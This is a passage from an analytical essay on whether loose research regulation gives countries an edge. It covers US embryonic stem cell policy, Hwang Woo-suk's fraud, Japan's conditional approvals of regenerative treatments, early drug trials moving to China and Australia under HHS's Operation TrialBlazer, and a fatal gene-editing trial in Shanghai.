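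The paper leaves some doubt about whether the policy caused the whole drop. Bush announced the policy in August 2001, but American output that year was already about half the expected level, and the economists allow six months to a year between starting a project and publishing it. The fall in 2001 therefore probably reflects uncertainty after the 2000 election more than the rule. The economists also compared the output with research on animal and adult stem cells, and there they found a clear American decline only in 2002–03. They distrusted this comparison because a laboratory could easily switch from human embryonic cells to the other kinds, so the policy could have affected both.

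Löser, Kobold and colleagues (2012), in *Scope and Impact of International Research in Human Pluripotent Stem Cells*, objected to using RNA interference as a benchmark. They argued that any competent molecular biology laboratory could take it up, while embryonic stem cells were rare, hard to grow and required specially trained staff. They counted only papers that reported experiments on the cells, and credited each to the country of its corresponding author, the scientist responsible for the paper. By this count, the American share was 41.2% in 2002–06 and 41.6% in 2007–11. For 2004 they counted 41 American papers, twice as many as in the figures behind the 2006 letter.

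### Where the loss fell

Bush's rule most directly affected the derivation of new lines, which Moon and Cho (2014) examined separately in *Differential Impact of Science Policy on Subfields of Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research*. The American share of derivation research fell from 25% in 1998–2001 to 13.9% in 2002–05, while China, Britain and South Korea all gained. Over the same years the American share of research on how the cells specialise rose from 25% to 31.6%, and its share of research on medical uses rose by a similar amount. Derivation accounted for fewer than a tenth of the papers, so the early percentages are based on very few publications. The American share of derivation research for 1998–2008 as a whole was 24%, so it must have risen well above 13.9% after 2005.

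*Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States* (Vakili, McGahan and colleagues, 2015) compared 1,847 papers on human embryonic stem cells with tens of thousands on other stem cells and on RNA interference. It counted each paper once for every country with an author on it. The United States had 34% of the embryonic stem cell papers, 31% of those on other stem cells and 34% of those on RNA interference. By this measure, the policy had no lasting effect on the country's total output.

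Five states, including California and Massachusetts, began funding the research in 2005–06. The same data show that publications in those states rose from about 2007, while publications in states that never funded it declined. American states spent $250 million on the field in 2007, nearly three times what the NIH spent the following year. Almost 30% of American papers had a foreign co-author, and these partners came disproportionately from countries with flexible rules. Some scientists have moved abroad to do monkey research, but a stem cell laboratory could leave the restricted step to a foreign partner without anyone emigrating.

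Countries with stricter national rules did much worse in embryonic stem cell research. Vakili and colleagues classed ten countries, including Germany, Italy, France and Japan, as constrained, typically because their laws forbade work on human embryonic stem cells. Together, these countries produced 11% of embryonic stem cell papers, compared with 28% of papers on other stem cells in the same years and 25% of papers on RNA interference.

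That comparison depends partly on how Japan is classified. Furman and colleagues and Moon and Cho both count it as permissive, but Levine cites a report that bureaucratic hurdles held up even acceptable projects there. The gap remains without Japan, since the other nine countries had about 7% of the embryonic stem cell papers, against roughly 19% and 15% in the comparison fields. Strict laws did not stop all research. Germany banned deriving embryonic stem cell lines but let scientists import older ones, and its output grew between 2007 and 2011.

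### Why the counts disagree

Most of the disagreement comes from which papers the researchers counted, which field they used for comparison and which years they covered. Levine counted papers that cited a few early articles, as did Furman and colleagues, so both included some neighbouring research and missed work that cited none of those articles. Löser and colleagues counted only experiments on the cells themselves. The choice of RNA interference as a comparison also matters, because Americans led nearly three-quarters of its founding papers but only about a third of those on human embryonic stem cells. An American share of 36% in stem cell research looks poor beside 47% in RNA interference, but Moon and Cho found that the American share of RNA interference research fell throughout the decade while its share of stem cell research rose. Finally, a study that ends in 2004 includes the dip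 but not the recovery.

Together, the studies suggest that withholding federal money delayed American work by about three years and moved it towards rich universities, generous states and foreign partners, with the sharpest loss in derivation. They also suggest that national legal restrictions reduced countries' share of the field, which did not recover in the period studied. This supports Premise 2, but mainly for restrictions that covered private as well as public research. Even that conclusion needs some caution, since countries that restrict embryo research may differ from others in ways that affect their science.

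The American recovery also bears on premise 3. In one sense the country loosened its rules and won back what it had lost, because states and donors paid for work that the federal government would not support. But the federal limit did not change during this recovery. When Obama lifted it, there was little left to regain, since Löser and colleagues put the American share at 40.7% in 2011, close to the level under Bush. Papers are also a rough measure of advantage. Vakili and colleagues caution that the policy may have affected patents, licences and drug development, which they did not measure.

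A rival can still benefit from another country's restraint. Vakili and colleagues cite research by Dominique McMahon, whose interviewees in China, India and Brazil said that American reluctance made the field strategic to enter. This advantage, *a* in the two-state model, seems to have been modest in this case, at least against a country with as many funding sources as the United States.

### Hwang Woo-suk's cloned embryos

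Hwang Woo-suk, a veterinary scientist at Seoul National University, reported in *Science* in 2004 that his team had cloned a human embryo and derived a stem cell line from it. In 2005 he reported lines that matched individual patients. In this method, called somatic cell nuclear transfer, scientists replace the nucleus of an egg with the nucleus of a patient's body cell and grow the result into an early embryo. The embryo's stem cells would carry the patient's genes, so the immune system would be less likely to reject tissue grown from them. Moon and Cho recall that the news caused a stir among American scientists about how restrictive their own country's policy was.

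The method uses large numbers of human eggs, which doctors obtain through hormone treatment and surgery. In November 2005 Hwang admitted that junior women in the laboratory had supplied eggs for the research. A young researcher whose career depends on the head of the laboratory cannot easily refuse, and the Nuremberg Code requires consent free of pressure. Investigators then found that the team had fabricated its results and that the patient-matched lines did not exist, and *Science* retracted both papers in January 2006.

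Premise 1 was true of Hwang's laboratory, which failed to protect its egg donors. Premise 2 was false, because the laboratory had no lead. If the US government had relaxed its rules in 2005 to match him, it would have made a moral compromise to catch up with something nobody had done.

One fraud does not discredit South Korean stem cell research in general. In Vakili and colleagues' data, the country had about 5% of the world's papers on human embryonic stem cells but 2–3% in the comparison fields, so it was putting real effort into the subject. However, its papers from 2007 to 2011 tended to appear in less influential journals than the American ones. Owen-Smith and McCormick mentioned the retractions in their letter, but still gave "foreign research successes" as a reason for concern about American competitiveness.

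### The breakthrough from Japan

Japan, one of the countries that had done poorly in embryonic stem cell research, produced the discovery that did most to change the field. In 2007 Shinya Yamanaka's group in Kyoto turned adult human cells back into cells that can develop into almost any tissue, called induced pluripotent stem cells, or iPS cells. Making them requires no eggs and destroys no embryos. Laboratories can also make them from a patient's own cells, which would give the genetic match that Hwang had claimed to achieve by cloning.

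A limit on one method gives scientists a reason to look for another, but there is not enough evidence to say that Japan's rules caused the discovery of iPS cells. Several American groups also published pioneering work on these cells, and one success is little evidence of a restriction's average effect. Still, Japan's share of embryonic stem cell papers is a poor measure of its research because it leaves out the iPS cell discovery, the most important work happening there.

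Leadership in embryonic stem cell research also did not carry over to iPS research. Löser and colleagues found that Sweden, Singapore, Israel and South Korea, all significant in embryonic stem cell research, played no major part in iPS research by the end of 2011. The United States, which was supposedly behind, produced almost half of that year's iPS papers. This weakens premise 2, because a lead has little value if rivals can bypass it with a new technique within a few years.

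### Japan loosens its rules for selling treatments

Japan then became the permissive country in a different part of the field. In November 2014 it introduced a faster route to market for regenerative products, which use living cells or genes to repair the body. According to *Country-specific regulation and international standardization of cell-based therapeutic products*, the product must be of a kind that varies, as living cells do. Regulators must be able to presume that it works, and its harms must not be large compared with its expected benefits. The health ministry can then approve it for up to seven years while the company gathers proof from patients who receive it. Before the term ends, the company must apply again for full approval.

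Japan made the change for economic as well as medical reasons. It was part of a growth strategy to make the country a world leader in regenerative medicine, according to Hakariya, Ozaki and colleagues (2025) in *Japan's Conditional/Time‐Limited Early Approval System in Regenerative Medicine*. The change attracted foreign business, including a British firm, Cell Therapy Ltd, which announced plans to enter Japan and praised its "very innovative and appealing regulatory pathway", according to *Current and emerging global themes in the bioethics of regenerative medicine*.

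The new route changed a substantive limit by lowering the evidence a company needs before it may sell a treatment to sick people. Companies ordinarily pay for large trials first, but under this route patients and the public insurance system pay for the treatment while the company is still finding out whether it works.

HeartSheet, which the company Terumo developed with Osaka University, was the first product to take this route. Doctors took muscle from the patient's thigh, grew its cells into thin sheets and then opened the chest to lay five of them on the heart. The ministry approved it in September 2015 based on a trial of seven patients with no control group. The amount of blood the heart's main chamber pumped out with each beat stayed the same in five patients and fell in two. Public insurance covered the treatment, at 14.76 million yen (about $99,000).

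American supporters of looser rules soon pointed to Japan. Backers of the REGROW bill, which reached Congress in 2016, wanted treatments to bypass the FDA's usual testing and approval, and argued that the United States had to keep pace. HeartSheet was then the only product Japan had conditionally approved, so there was no evidence that the Japanese system produced treatments that worked. The bill failed, but Congress created a faster review for promising regenerative treatments in the 21st Century Cures Act. To qualify, a company must still file an investigational new drug application (IND) with supporting data.

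Terumo had five years to compare 60 treated patients with 120 who did not receive the sheets. *Review Mechanisms for Advanced Medical Therapies in Japan and Thailand* reports that Terumo had recruited fewer than ten patients halfway through, and the ministry extended the deadline by three years. Doctors took muscle from 60 patients for the main analysis, but 11 never received the sheets, nine because the cultured cells did not meet the specification. The results showed no benefit in survival or heart function.

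In July 2024, advisers to the Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare refused full approval for HeartSheet, and Terumo decided the next day to stop sales. The ministry's *Report on the Deliberation Results* (2024) nevertheless held that the original presumption of efficacy "was not inappropriate". Hakariya and colleagues consider the final decision fair but question the first approval, with good reason given that the trial had only seven patients. It took almost nine years to find out that HeartSheet did not work, and in that time dozens of seriously ill people had chest surgery to receive it.

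Other products began with better evidence. Hakariya and colleagues list the evidence regulators saw for the first four. Science Japan, a government science agency's news service, reports the figures for two iPS cell products that the ministry approved in March 2026.

| Product and year of conditional approval | Condition | Evidence at approval | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| HeartSheet, 2015 | Heart failure | 7 patients, none improved | Ministry refused full approval in 2024 |
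| Stemirac, 2018 | Spinal cord injury | 12 of 13 patients improved, no control group | Expert panel backed full approval in October 2026 |
| Collategene, 2019 | Blocked arteries in the limbs | Small randomised trial and one uncontrolled study, both with some improvement | Company halted sales in 2024 and the authorisation expired |
| Delytact, 2021 | Brain tumour | 12 of 13 patients alive after a year, no control group | Still conditional in November 2024 |
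| ReHeart, 2026 | Heart failure | All 8 patients improved | First insured operation in September 2026 |
| Amchepry, 2026 | Parkinson's disease | Transplanted cells made dopamine in all 6 patients whom doctors could assess | First patient treated in October 2026 |

Stemirac is the strongest argument for the scheme. According to Pharma Japan, a trade newspaper, it is close to becoming the first regenerative product to move from conditional to full approval. People with spinal cord injuries, who have few alternatives, could get it almost eight years earlier than if Japan had waited for this decision. But some patients partly recover without it, so the original finding of improvement in 12 of 13 patients could not show how much of the improvement came from the cells.

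Japan has since tightened the terms. *Regulatory Convergence in Cell and Gene Therapy* reports that in March 2024 the ministry issued its first dedicated guidance on which products qualify and how companies should plan to prove that those products work. The council that advises on insurance prices backed halving the profit element in the price of conditionally approved products in November 2025, and an industry group warned that the change could discourage research. ReHeart will show whether Japan has learned from HeartSheet. The same research group developed it for the same disease, using heart muscle grown from iPS cells, and it reached the market after a trial with one more patient than HeartSheet's.

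## Early drug trials moving to China and Australia

Japan loosened its rules partly to attract foreign companies. Early drug trials show on a much larger scale that research goes where it can start quickly. On 22 June 2026 the US health department, HHS, launched Operation TrialBlazer, a reform programme based on that evidence, to bring such trials back to the United States. Kennedy said in the announcement that "we have built a system that drives too much clinical research overseas".

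### How much has moved

The concern is mainly about Phase 1 trials, the small first studies that check a new drug's safety in people and find a dose. According to HHS, China's share of the world's Phase 1 trials passed America's for the first time in 2021. In 2024 China registered over 7,100 trials of all phases, 39% of the world total. The United States registered about 6,000, according to *The New Biotech Cold War* (2025), a report by the Coalition for Prosperous America, which lobbies for domestic producers.

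HHS also says that global companies spent over $137 billion in 2025 on licenses to develop and sell drugs from China. Totals like this normally include payments that are due only if a drug succeeds, so the companies have probably paid much less so far. Large drug companies now license about a third of their experimental molecules from Chinese laboratories, up from about a tenth a couple of years earlier, according to Asimov Press' *China's Clinical Trial Boom*.

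Other counts give different dates and shares. *From Free Rider to Innovator*, a 2026 working paper by the economists Barwick, Xia and Xia, found that China had overtaken the United States in yearly registered trials by 2020, four years before the date HHS gives. Bollyky (2026), a global health specialist who testified to a House subcommittee in July, put China's share of trial starts at roughly 30% in 2024, up from 1% in 2009. The results probably depend on which registries and kinds of study each count includes, but every count shows a very large rise.

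Much of that rise comes from growth within China, not from trials leaving the United States. A brief on the economists' study by SCCEI, a Stanford University centre that studies the Chinese economy, attributes 88% of the increase since 2015 to domestic Chinese firms. When a Shanghai company tests its own drug in Shanghai, no trial has left the United States. A country's share of trials can also fall while its own number stays the same. If the United States ran 6,000 trials a year while the world total rose from 12,000 to 18,000, its share would drop from a half to a third even though no trials had moved abroad.

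Some trials leave for speed and lower cost. Bollyky told the subcommittee that early trials in China are three to five times faster than American ones and cost a third to a half as much. A small company with enough money for 18 months may not survive a slow start at home. So premise 2 is right in the broad sense that China has an advantage in early trials, but it is harder to say how much of that advantage comes from weaker protections.

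### Where the American time goes

HHS gives figures for three steps between a promising molecule and the first American patient. For each step, the table separates the substantive limit, which protects participants, from the part that only takes time.

| Step | Time | What protects participants | What only takes time |
|---|---|---|---|
| From requesting a pre-IND meeting with the FDA to filing the IND | 380 days on average | Animal and manufacturing data showing that the drug is safe enough to try | Surplus data, unclear requirements, up to 60 days' wait for the meeting |
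| FDA review of the IND | 30 days | Reviewers can stop an unsafe trial | Very little |
| IRB approval, contracts and other requirements | Up to 13 months | The IRB's judgement on risk and consent | Repeated reviews, boards that wait for the IND, bargaining over budgets |

The sponsor (the company or institution responsible for the trial) usually spends most of the 380 days making the drug, running animal studies and writing up the results, rather than waiting for the FDA. HHS cites no source for the average and says the times vary over a range of almost 700 days because drugs and companies differ so much.

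HHS blames much of the excess on guesswork by sponsors, who submit too much because the FDA has not clearly told them what it needs before a first trial. Some file more than six months of stability data, which show that a drug does not degrade in storage, when FDA guidance asks only for enough to cover the length of the trial. In a four-week study, the extra months of data do not make participants safer. This burden is procedural, and companies partly impose it on themselves.

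The FDA believes that clearer requirements could save sponsors up to 6 to 12 months. Twelve months is almost as long as the average interval, so that figure is plausible only if much of the saving would come from work sponsors do before they ask for the meeting.

The FDA's formal review is short and, if anything, quicker than China's. China set a limit of 60 working days for its review in 2018 and cut it to 30 working days, or about six weeks, in some pilot cities in 2024.

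The last 13 months combine IRB approval and contract negotiation. IRB approval enforces substantive limits, but much of the time it takes is avoidable. Some boards won't look at a protocol, the document that sets out how a trial will run, until the IND has taken effect, so two reviews that could overlap happen one after the other. Contract negotiation has nothing to do with research ethics. Hospitals and sponsors bargain over who pays for what, and agreeing on a budget can take from a couple of weeks to several months. Letting researchers expose participants to more risk would not speed this up. The National Cancer Institute, a federal research agency, recommends opening a trial site within 90 days, but according to some data, sites take well over 160.

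The average for the first step plus the maximum for the last comes to about 800 days, and the FDA's review accounts for less than 4% of that. Few drugs will match this total, since it mixes an average with a maximum. But it weakens premise 3, because the largest delays Americans could remove have little to do with limits on what researchers may do to people.

Trials also start slowly because they lack patients. HHS cites a 2024 study in which fewer than 5% of cancer patients received treatment in a trial, although more than 70% were willing to. Doctors have little time to identify and refer patients, and many patients live far from a trial site. Strict eligibility criteria exclude others. Some of these criteria protect frail people from drugs they could not tolerate, so relaxing them can weaken that protection.

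### Why China is faster and cheaper

The time it takes to secure approval for a human trial in China fell from 501 days to 87, according to the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank. Part of the drop came from the "implied license" that the Chinese regulator introduced in July 2018, described in *Advanced therapy medicinal products in China*. It lets a trial go ahead if the regulator raises no objection in time, as the American investigational new drug (IND) process has long done. The change also cut the time limit for reviewing a trial application from 90 to 60 days.

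On its main route, China gained speed by clearing a backlog and adopting a default that the United States already had. The 501-day queue for applications had not made anyone safer. Premise 1 therefore explains little of this part of China's advantage.

Investigator-initiated trials do gain speed from lighter oversight. HHS notes that China uses them for cell and gene therapies, stem cells and drugs that carry radiation to tumours, "with some tradeoffs around oversight and quality control". Participants have died in such trials, and China introduced new rules for them in 2026. Bollyky describes companies using early patient data to see which compounds hit their targets, refine those compounds, overtake competitors and attract licensing deals. For these therapies, both premise 1 and premise 2 have real support.

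China also has advantages that no change in American research rules could reproduce. Bollyky lists its many "treatment-naive" patients, who have not yet been treated for their disease. Earlier drugs do not confound their results, and some may join because a trial is the best care they can get. If so, part of China's advantage comes from poorer access to medicine, which is not worth imitating. Chinese wages are also lower, and many seriously ill people go to large city hospitals, so one site can enrol a lot of them.

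The Chinese government has also spent heavily. In *The Future of U.S.–China Biotechnology Competition* (2025), the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, which advises Congress, attributes China's progress to trial reform, government investment funds and closer links between early research and large-scale manufacturing. It also accuses China of years of unfair trade practices. Williams (2026), in *China’s surging biotech sector represents both competition and lifeline for the US*, reports that China's new five-year plan aims for a biotechnology industry worth $522 billion by 2030.

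Insurance reform may have mattered more than any of this. In 2016 the Chinese government began adding new drugs to its national insurance list in return for price cuts, which gave companies a far larger market. According to the Stanford brief, the reform increased revenue from cancer drugs by 500% and cancer trial activity by 86%. Barwick and colleagues estimate that it explains 43% of the growth in cancer trials. Accumulated scientific knowledge and the movement of talent together explain another 24%, and other government policies had a minor effect.

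HHS cites this study on the speed of Chinese drug development but leaves out its finding about insurance. The omission matters because the United States can hardly copy the incentive of a bigger market for new drugs. It already has the market that companies most want, and over half of new drugs launch there first.

The estimate covers only cancer, and it explains why trials in China multiplied, mostly at Chinese firms, not why an American start-up would run its first trial abroad. Speed and cost probably matter more to the start-up. But if the estimate is even roughly right, weaker protection of participants explains only a small part of the overall growth.

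### Australia

Australia is a better test of the competition argument than China, because few people would call its protections weak. HHS describes it as a top-tier country for Phase 1 trials, with one of the world's highest rates of trials per person. Most early trials there use the Clinical Trial Notification scheme. An ethics committee must approve the study, and participants must give informed consent, as they would elsewhere. The sponsor then notifies the national regulator, which does not normally evaluate the safety data itself before the trial begins.

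According to HHS, a trial can begin fewer than 70 days after the sponsor submits a final protocol. Approval can take as little as 21 to 28 days, and sites open within 6 to 12 weeks. These figures come from a 2016 white paper by Novotech, which runs trials for drug firms and so has an interest in advertising speed. They are also slightly inconsistent, since 12 weeks is 84 days. But even 84 days is far shorter than 13 months, and the two periods are comparable because both begin once the sponsor has settled most of the science.

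So premise 1 is mostly false for Australia, yet the country still attracts trials. Trials start quickly there, even though they require consent and independent ethical review. An American reformer who wants the same speed could start by cutting steps that don't protect anyone.

In the United States, FDA scientists examine the toxicity and manufacturing data before anyone takes a new drug. In Australia, that work falls mainly to the ethics committee and its advisers. If the United States copied this arrangement, it would be making a substantive change to its safeguards and would shorten review by at most 30 days. Sponsors might save more time in preparation, because they would no longer have to assemble a full IND. HHS does not estimate how much, and does not propose to abandon the FDA's review.

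Australia also attracts companies by refunding part of smaller companies' research spending through the tax system. Fast approval is only one reason to run trials there, so matching it would not necessarily bring every trial back.

### What Operation TrialBlazer would change

Operation TrialBlazer includes dozens of measures. The ones that matter most for participants concern the data sponsors need before first testing a drug in people, the route to an IND, ethics review and payments.

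The FDA wants sponsors to submit only the manufacturing data that a first trial requires. For a small, short study, they would not need a finished commercial manufacturing process or an exhaustive list of impurities. Makers of cell and gene therapies could reuse data from one product to support the next. Most of these changes would eliminate work that the agency never required. Some could affect safety, however, because an impurity that nobody tested for can hurt a volunteer, and a new gene therapy may behave differently from the product that supplied the data. The risk depends on which tests the FDA lets companies postpone.

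The FDA's proposal on animal data most directly affects the people who take a drug first. The agency would accept tests in one animal species instead of two in certain cases, and it would let sponsors combine evidence from earlier human use, related drugs, cell models and computer simulations. Developing a monoclonal antibody, a laboratory-made protein that binds to one chosen target, can use hundreds of animals, and the FDA argues that some of the animal studies produce no useful information about people. The agency would consider who is taking the drug and how well scientists understand it, so it would presumably still require more animal testing before healthy volunteers take an unfamiliar kind of drug than before dying patients take a familiar one.

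That is a sensible way to decide which studies to drop, but dropping them is still a decision about how much risk volunteers may run. HHS promises to maintain safety standards, yet it does not propose to compare injuries in streamlined trials with injuries in earlier ones. Without that comparison, nobody will know whether the dropped studies protected volunteers or were only procedural burdens.

The expedited-IND pilot has advanced furthest of these measures. A sponsor works with a "qualified research institution", such as a university hospital or a contract research organisation (a company that runs trials for others). The institution advises on the toxicity, manufacturing and clinical parts of the application. The FDA (2026) published the final design on 15 September and accepted applications until 30 October.

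Sponsors now often get one formal meeting with the FDA before they file. In the pilot, the FDA explains, they submit each part of the application when it is ready, usually starting with the animal data, and receive comments on it. The 30-day review begins only when the last part arrives. The institution can start ethics review and contract talks while the FDA does its work.

Wicks (2026) reports in *FDA's Expedited IND Pilot Comes Into Focus* that the FDA acknowledged some of the biggest savings may come from running two reviews at once. This overlap does not weaken either review, so this part of the pilot is a purely procedural reform.

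The institution's role raises a more serious concern about conflicts of interest. The FDA says an institution could bring established relationships with IRBs or run trial sites itself. In principle, one organisation might help to write an application, recommend it to the FDA, earn money from the trial and have close ties to the board that must approve it. The FDA still makes the final decision on the IND, but an ethics committee protects participants only if it feels free to reject a trial. In August, Wicks listed conflicts of interest among the unsettled questions.

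The FDA is considering a rule under which one institutional review board (IRB) would review a trial for all its sites. This would eliminate duplicate reviews without changing the standard of review. It would also make that board's review more important, since no other committee would catch what it misses.

**Payments to participants.** Patients in trials can face travel costs and insurance co-payments, and payment for taking part can be taxed or endanger their eligibility for Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes. Federal anti-kickback laws forbid paying people to steer business towards services that federal health programmes fund, so sponsors are cautious about offering financial help. In June, the HHS inspector general asked the public whether to change the exceptions to these laws. *HHS, responding to China’s rise, moves to fast-track early drug research* (Gardner,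 2026) reports that HHS was examining whether sponsors could legally pay stipends as well as reimburse expenses.

Reimbursing a bus fare or a co-payment removes an obstacle to joining a trial without pressuring anyone. A large stipend may lead someone short of money to accept a risk they would otherwise refuse, and the Nuremberg judges required a free choice. But refusing to pay people for their time does not make them less poor, and unpaid trials tend to leave out those who cannot afford to join. HHS accepts that payment must be balanced against ethical protections but does not say how large a payment would be too large.

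The FDA also issued draft guidance under which one rigorous late-stage trial, plus confirmatory evidence, can often support a drug's approval. The agency traditionally expected two trials. The change affects patients who later take the drug more than it affects trial participants.

Most of the programme is still at an early stage. The FDA opened a telephone line for sponsors planning Phase 1 trials and published a web page on manufacturing data. Its guidance on reducing animal studies, issued between December 2025 and May 2026, was still in draft when HHS launched the plan. *Acting FDA commissioner touts strong interest in early-stage trial pilot*, from the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society, reports that Kyle Diamantas, the acting head of the FDA, said in November that there was significant interest in the pilot. It is too early to tell whether these reforms have brought any trials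 back to the United States.

### Supporters and critics

The biotechnology industry strongly supports the plan. California Life Sciences, a trade group, called it the "strategic, targeted response the moment requires". Jacob Becraft heads Strand Therapeutics and sits on the board of the Biotechnology Innovation Organization (BIO), the main American industry group. He had told Congress in March that faster trials give China a huge advantage, according to Bio.News' *BIO Board member advises Congress on China’s clinical trial competition*.

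BIO also worked with the FDA on the plan, its chief executive, John Crowley, told Reuters (Beasley, 2026, *BIO CEO says more consistency needed in FDA review process*). That same month, the Reagan-Udall Foundation's *Enhancing Early-Stage Drug Development in the United States* (2026) reported on a BIO-funded meeting on the same subject. Consulting companies is not improper, since they know best where their applications get stuck. But they also gain whenever the FDA drops a requirement, and the volunteers who carry the risk have no comparable lobby.

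Criticism of the pilot has mostly been practical. Drug industry groups asked the FDA to clarify the research institutions' role, according to RAPS's *Pharmaceutical groups raise questions about FDA’s expedited IND pilot*. Wicks wondered how far sponsors could rely on interim advice, which does not normally bind the agency, and whether the extra meetings would save staff time or just move the work earlier.

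A broader criticism is that cutting paperwork is the wrong way to seek an American advantage, because abolishing duplicate reviews will not replace lost research grants. The experts whom Williams interviewed wanted more predictable funding as well as more predictable regulation. Six years earlier, Moore had made a similar point for Brookings, warning about declining public investment.

BIO's own proposals partly support this criticism. *BIO unveils plan for US to remain biotech's 'global leader'* (Wu, 2026) reports that BIO published a plan called BioAdvance on 10 November 2026, two months after China released its five-year plan. BIO's *National Security* page lists the plan's seven priorities. Three concern trials: a faster path to first use in people, simpler development at every stage and better access for patients. The other four are a White House biotechnology office, steady support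 for academic and government research, more American contract manufacturing, and stronger patents and incentives for investors.

Fewer than half of the industry's seven priorities involve trial rules, and none includes weaker consent or an end to ethics review. Crowley's earlier requests to the Senate were similar. Bio.News' *BIO CEO John Crowley tells Senate how to support biotech* lists less administration, wider use of single IRBs and less animal testing. Only the last concerns a substantive limit on research. The American companies most exposed to Chinese competition are mainly asking for speed and money, a much narrower request than the op-ed writers' call to ease restrictions generally.

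### Whether trial counts measure innovation

In the headline numbers, a trial of a new kind of drug counts the same as a trial of a close copy, so a country could register thousands of studies and discover very little. For years, people often described Chinese companies this way because they concentrated on "me-too" drugs, which are slight variations on existing medicines.

Better measures show a smaller Chinese lead, and sometimes none. ITIF (2026) counted only trials of the most innovative drugs and found that the American share fell from 45% in 2016 to 33% in 2025, while China's rose sixfold to 30%. The United States was therefore still slightly ahead, although HHS's count of all registered trials had put China well ahead a year earlier.

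The objection is therefore a reason to revise the size of China's lead, but it doesn't explain China's progress, because a sixfold rise in trials of the newest drugs cannot consist of copies. The Stanford brief reports that Chinese trials aimed at previously unexplored biological mechanisms rose by 49–123% relative to the United States. ITIF found that 30% of the field's top academic researchers worked in China between 2019 and 2023, compared with 27% in the United States. China would have this advantage under any trial rules.

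Trial counts also encourage people to think of medicine as a contest in which one country's gain is another's loss. The two-state model assumes the same when it subtracts *a* from the stricter state. This assumption may hold for jobs and patents, but it is largely wrong for treatments. An American with cancer can benefit from a drug first tested in Shanghai, provided the evidence is good enough for the FDA, which has refused to approve some drugs tested only in China.

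## Two children treated with experimental gene editing in 2025

In early 2025, a team in Philadelphia and a team in Shanghai each treated one child with a gene editor built to correct that child's own mutation. The American team needed the FDA's permission, while the Chinese team needed only its hospital's. The American child did well, and the Chinese child died within a week. The rules contributed to this difference, but the children's diseases and treatments were so different that the outcomes alone cannot prove it.

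Both teams used base editing. The original form of CRISPR cuts both strands of DNA and relies on the cell to repair the break, which can introduce errors. A base editor finds its target in the same way but chemically converts one of DNA's four letters (A, C, G and T) into another without cutting both strands. It suits diseases caused by a single wrong letter.

KJ Muldoon was a baby with a life-threatening metabolic disorder that let ammonia build up in his blood. He received his first intravenous infusion of a gene editor at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia in February 2025, as Borrell recounts in *A couple paid more than $800,000 for a gene-editing therapy*. His doctors packed the editor into tiny particles of fat, which collect in the liver, where it was needed. Live Science's *6-year-old in China dies after experimental treatment, investigation finds* describes the treatment as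 a success, but less than two years have passed, too short a time to know how long the benefit will last.

The girl in Shanghai, whom reporters call Mei to protect her family, was six. She had Snijders Blok-Campeau syndrome, a rare disorder of brain development that affects speech and learning. In her CHD3 gene, one DNA letter was a T instead of a C. People with the syndrome typically have a normal lifespan, and Mei's case was mild, but her father worried that she might never live independently. He contacted Zilong Qiu, a neuroscientist at Shanghai Jiao Tong University School of Medicine, who agreed to develop a treatment.

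The brain is much harder to reach than the liver. The editor was too big for one carrier virus, so the team split its instructions between two, and both halves had to enter the same neuron (Palmgren 2026, *Brain-directed gene editing ends in death*). If each virus independently reached 30% of neurons, only 9% would get both. Zilong Qiu expected to need hundreds of trillions of viruses, injected into the fluid around the spinal cord. Doses that high can provoke dangerous immune reactions.

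The Shanghai treatment took longer than KJ's despite lighter oversight. Mei's family approached Zilong Qiu in July 2023, and doctors treated her 20 months later. KJ was still a baby at his first infusion, so his doctors went from diagnosis to treatment in less than a year. The FDA's 30-day review can't have taken much of that time. The Shanghai team had the harder scientific problem, and the two periods are not strictly comparable, but these cases provide no evidence for premise 2.

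### The warnings before Mei's treatment

After the death became public, the Shanghai city government set up an inquiry. Its findings were published on 13 November 2026 and reprinted in full in 中国宁波网's *上海公布"交大医学院基因编辑研究事件"调查结果* (2026). They make it possible to put the events in order.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 21 December 2024 | Zilong Qiu's team submits its animal research to *Nature* |
| 2 January 2025 | The ethics committee of Xinhua Hospital approves the trial |
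| February 2025 | The safety report on monkeys is complete |
| 20 February 2025 | The family signs the consent form |
| 24 March 2025 | Mei receives the injection |
| 31 March 2025 | Mei dies |
| 2 April 2025 | The ethics committee blames the treatment and calls for an end to the study |
| 18 February 2026 | *Nature* publishes the research |

The committee approved the trial before the monkey results existed. It knew that evidence was missing, because it had asked the team for more safety data and had not received them.

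The report, when it came, described moderate to severe liver damage in all four treated monkeys, one of which also had kidney damage. The inquiry found that Zilong Qiu's team did not promptly tell the doctor in charge of the clinical trial, so the hospital did not act on the warning. Mei's parents heard about the monkeys, but told *Science* that the researchers seemed unconcerned. The geneticist James Wilson thought the liver damage should have led to further studies at lower doses, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *Gene therapy trial characterised by hype and hubris*.

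The consent form mentioned serious complications but did not highlight the risk of death. Mei's parents said nobody discussed that risk with them in almost two years of planning. "We did not realize how unusual and dangerous many of the arrangements were," her father said later.

Within days of the injection, Mei had a fever, stopped urinating and lost most of her platelets, the cells that help blood to clot. She died of thrombotic microangiopathy, an immune reaction that fills small blood vessels with clots. The geneticist Robin Lovell-Badge told BioNews it was "far more likely that it was the virus overload that killed the child" than the base editing. If so, her death is evidence about the dose and delivery method and does not count against base editing.

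### Who paid

The family gave the project 5.34 million yuan, which the inquiry classed as donations. Of this, 3.46 million went to a company in Guangzhou that made the viruses, 1.38 million to a company in Sichuan that ran the animal safety tests, and 500,000 to an education foundation. The family also gave members of the research team cash and gifts worth about 1.06 million. Most of that went to Yang, the paper's first author, who received 900,000 yuan and expensive liquor. Zilong Qiu accepted liquor and electronics worth about 100,000. The recipients have since returned the money and gifts or handed them in. Together, the two sums roughly match the $860,000 the parents reported.

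Researchers who have taken a family's savings are in a poor position to advise that family to stop. Chinese law already forbade charging patients for unproven treatments. According to Live Science, Zilong Qiu told the parents that their money was going to his gene-therapy company, which then paid for the procedure.

Premise 1 is therefore true of this trial, though much of the weakness lay in how people applied the rules. The hospital had an ethics committee, the team tested the treatment on animals, and the parents signed a consent form. Joy Zhang, a sociologist at the University of Kent, described "the gap between what is intended and what has been put in place". The lack of national review was a weakness in the rules themselves, because it left nobody above the hospital committee to notice that a safety report had not arrived.

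### A paper without the patient

*Nature* published the team's animal research almost 11 months after Mei died. The team could have added what had happened during several rounds of revision, but the paper did not mention her death, the monkeys' liver damage or the family's money. An earlier public draft had thanked families for their participation and support.

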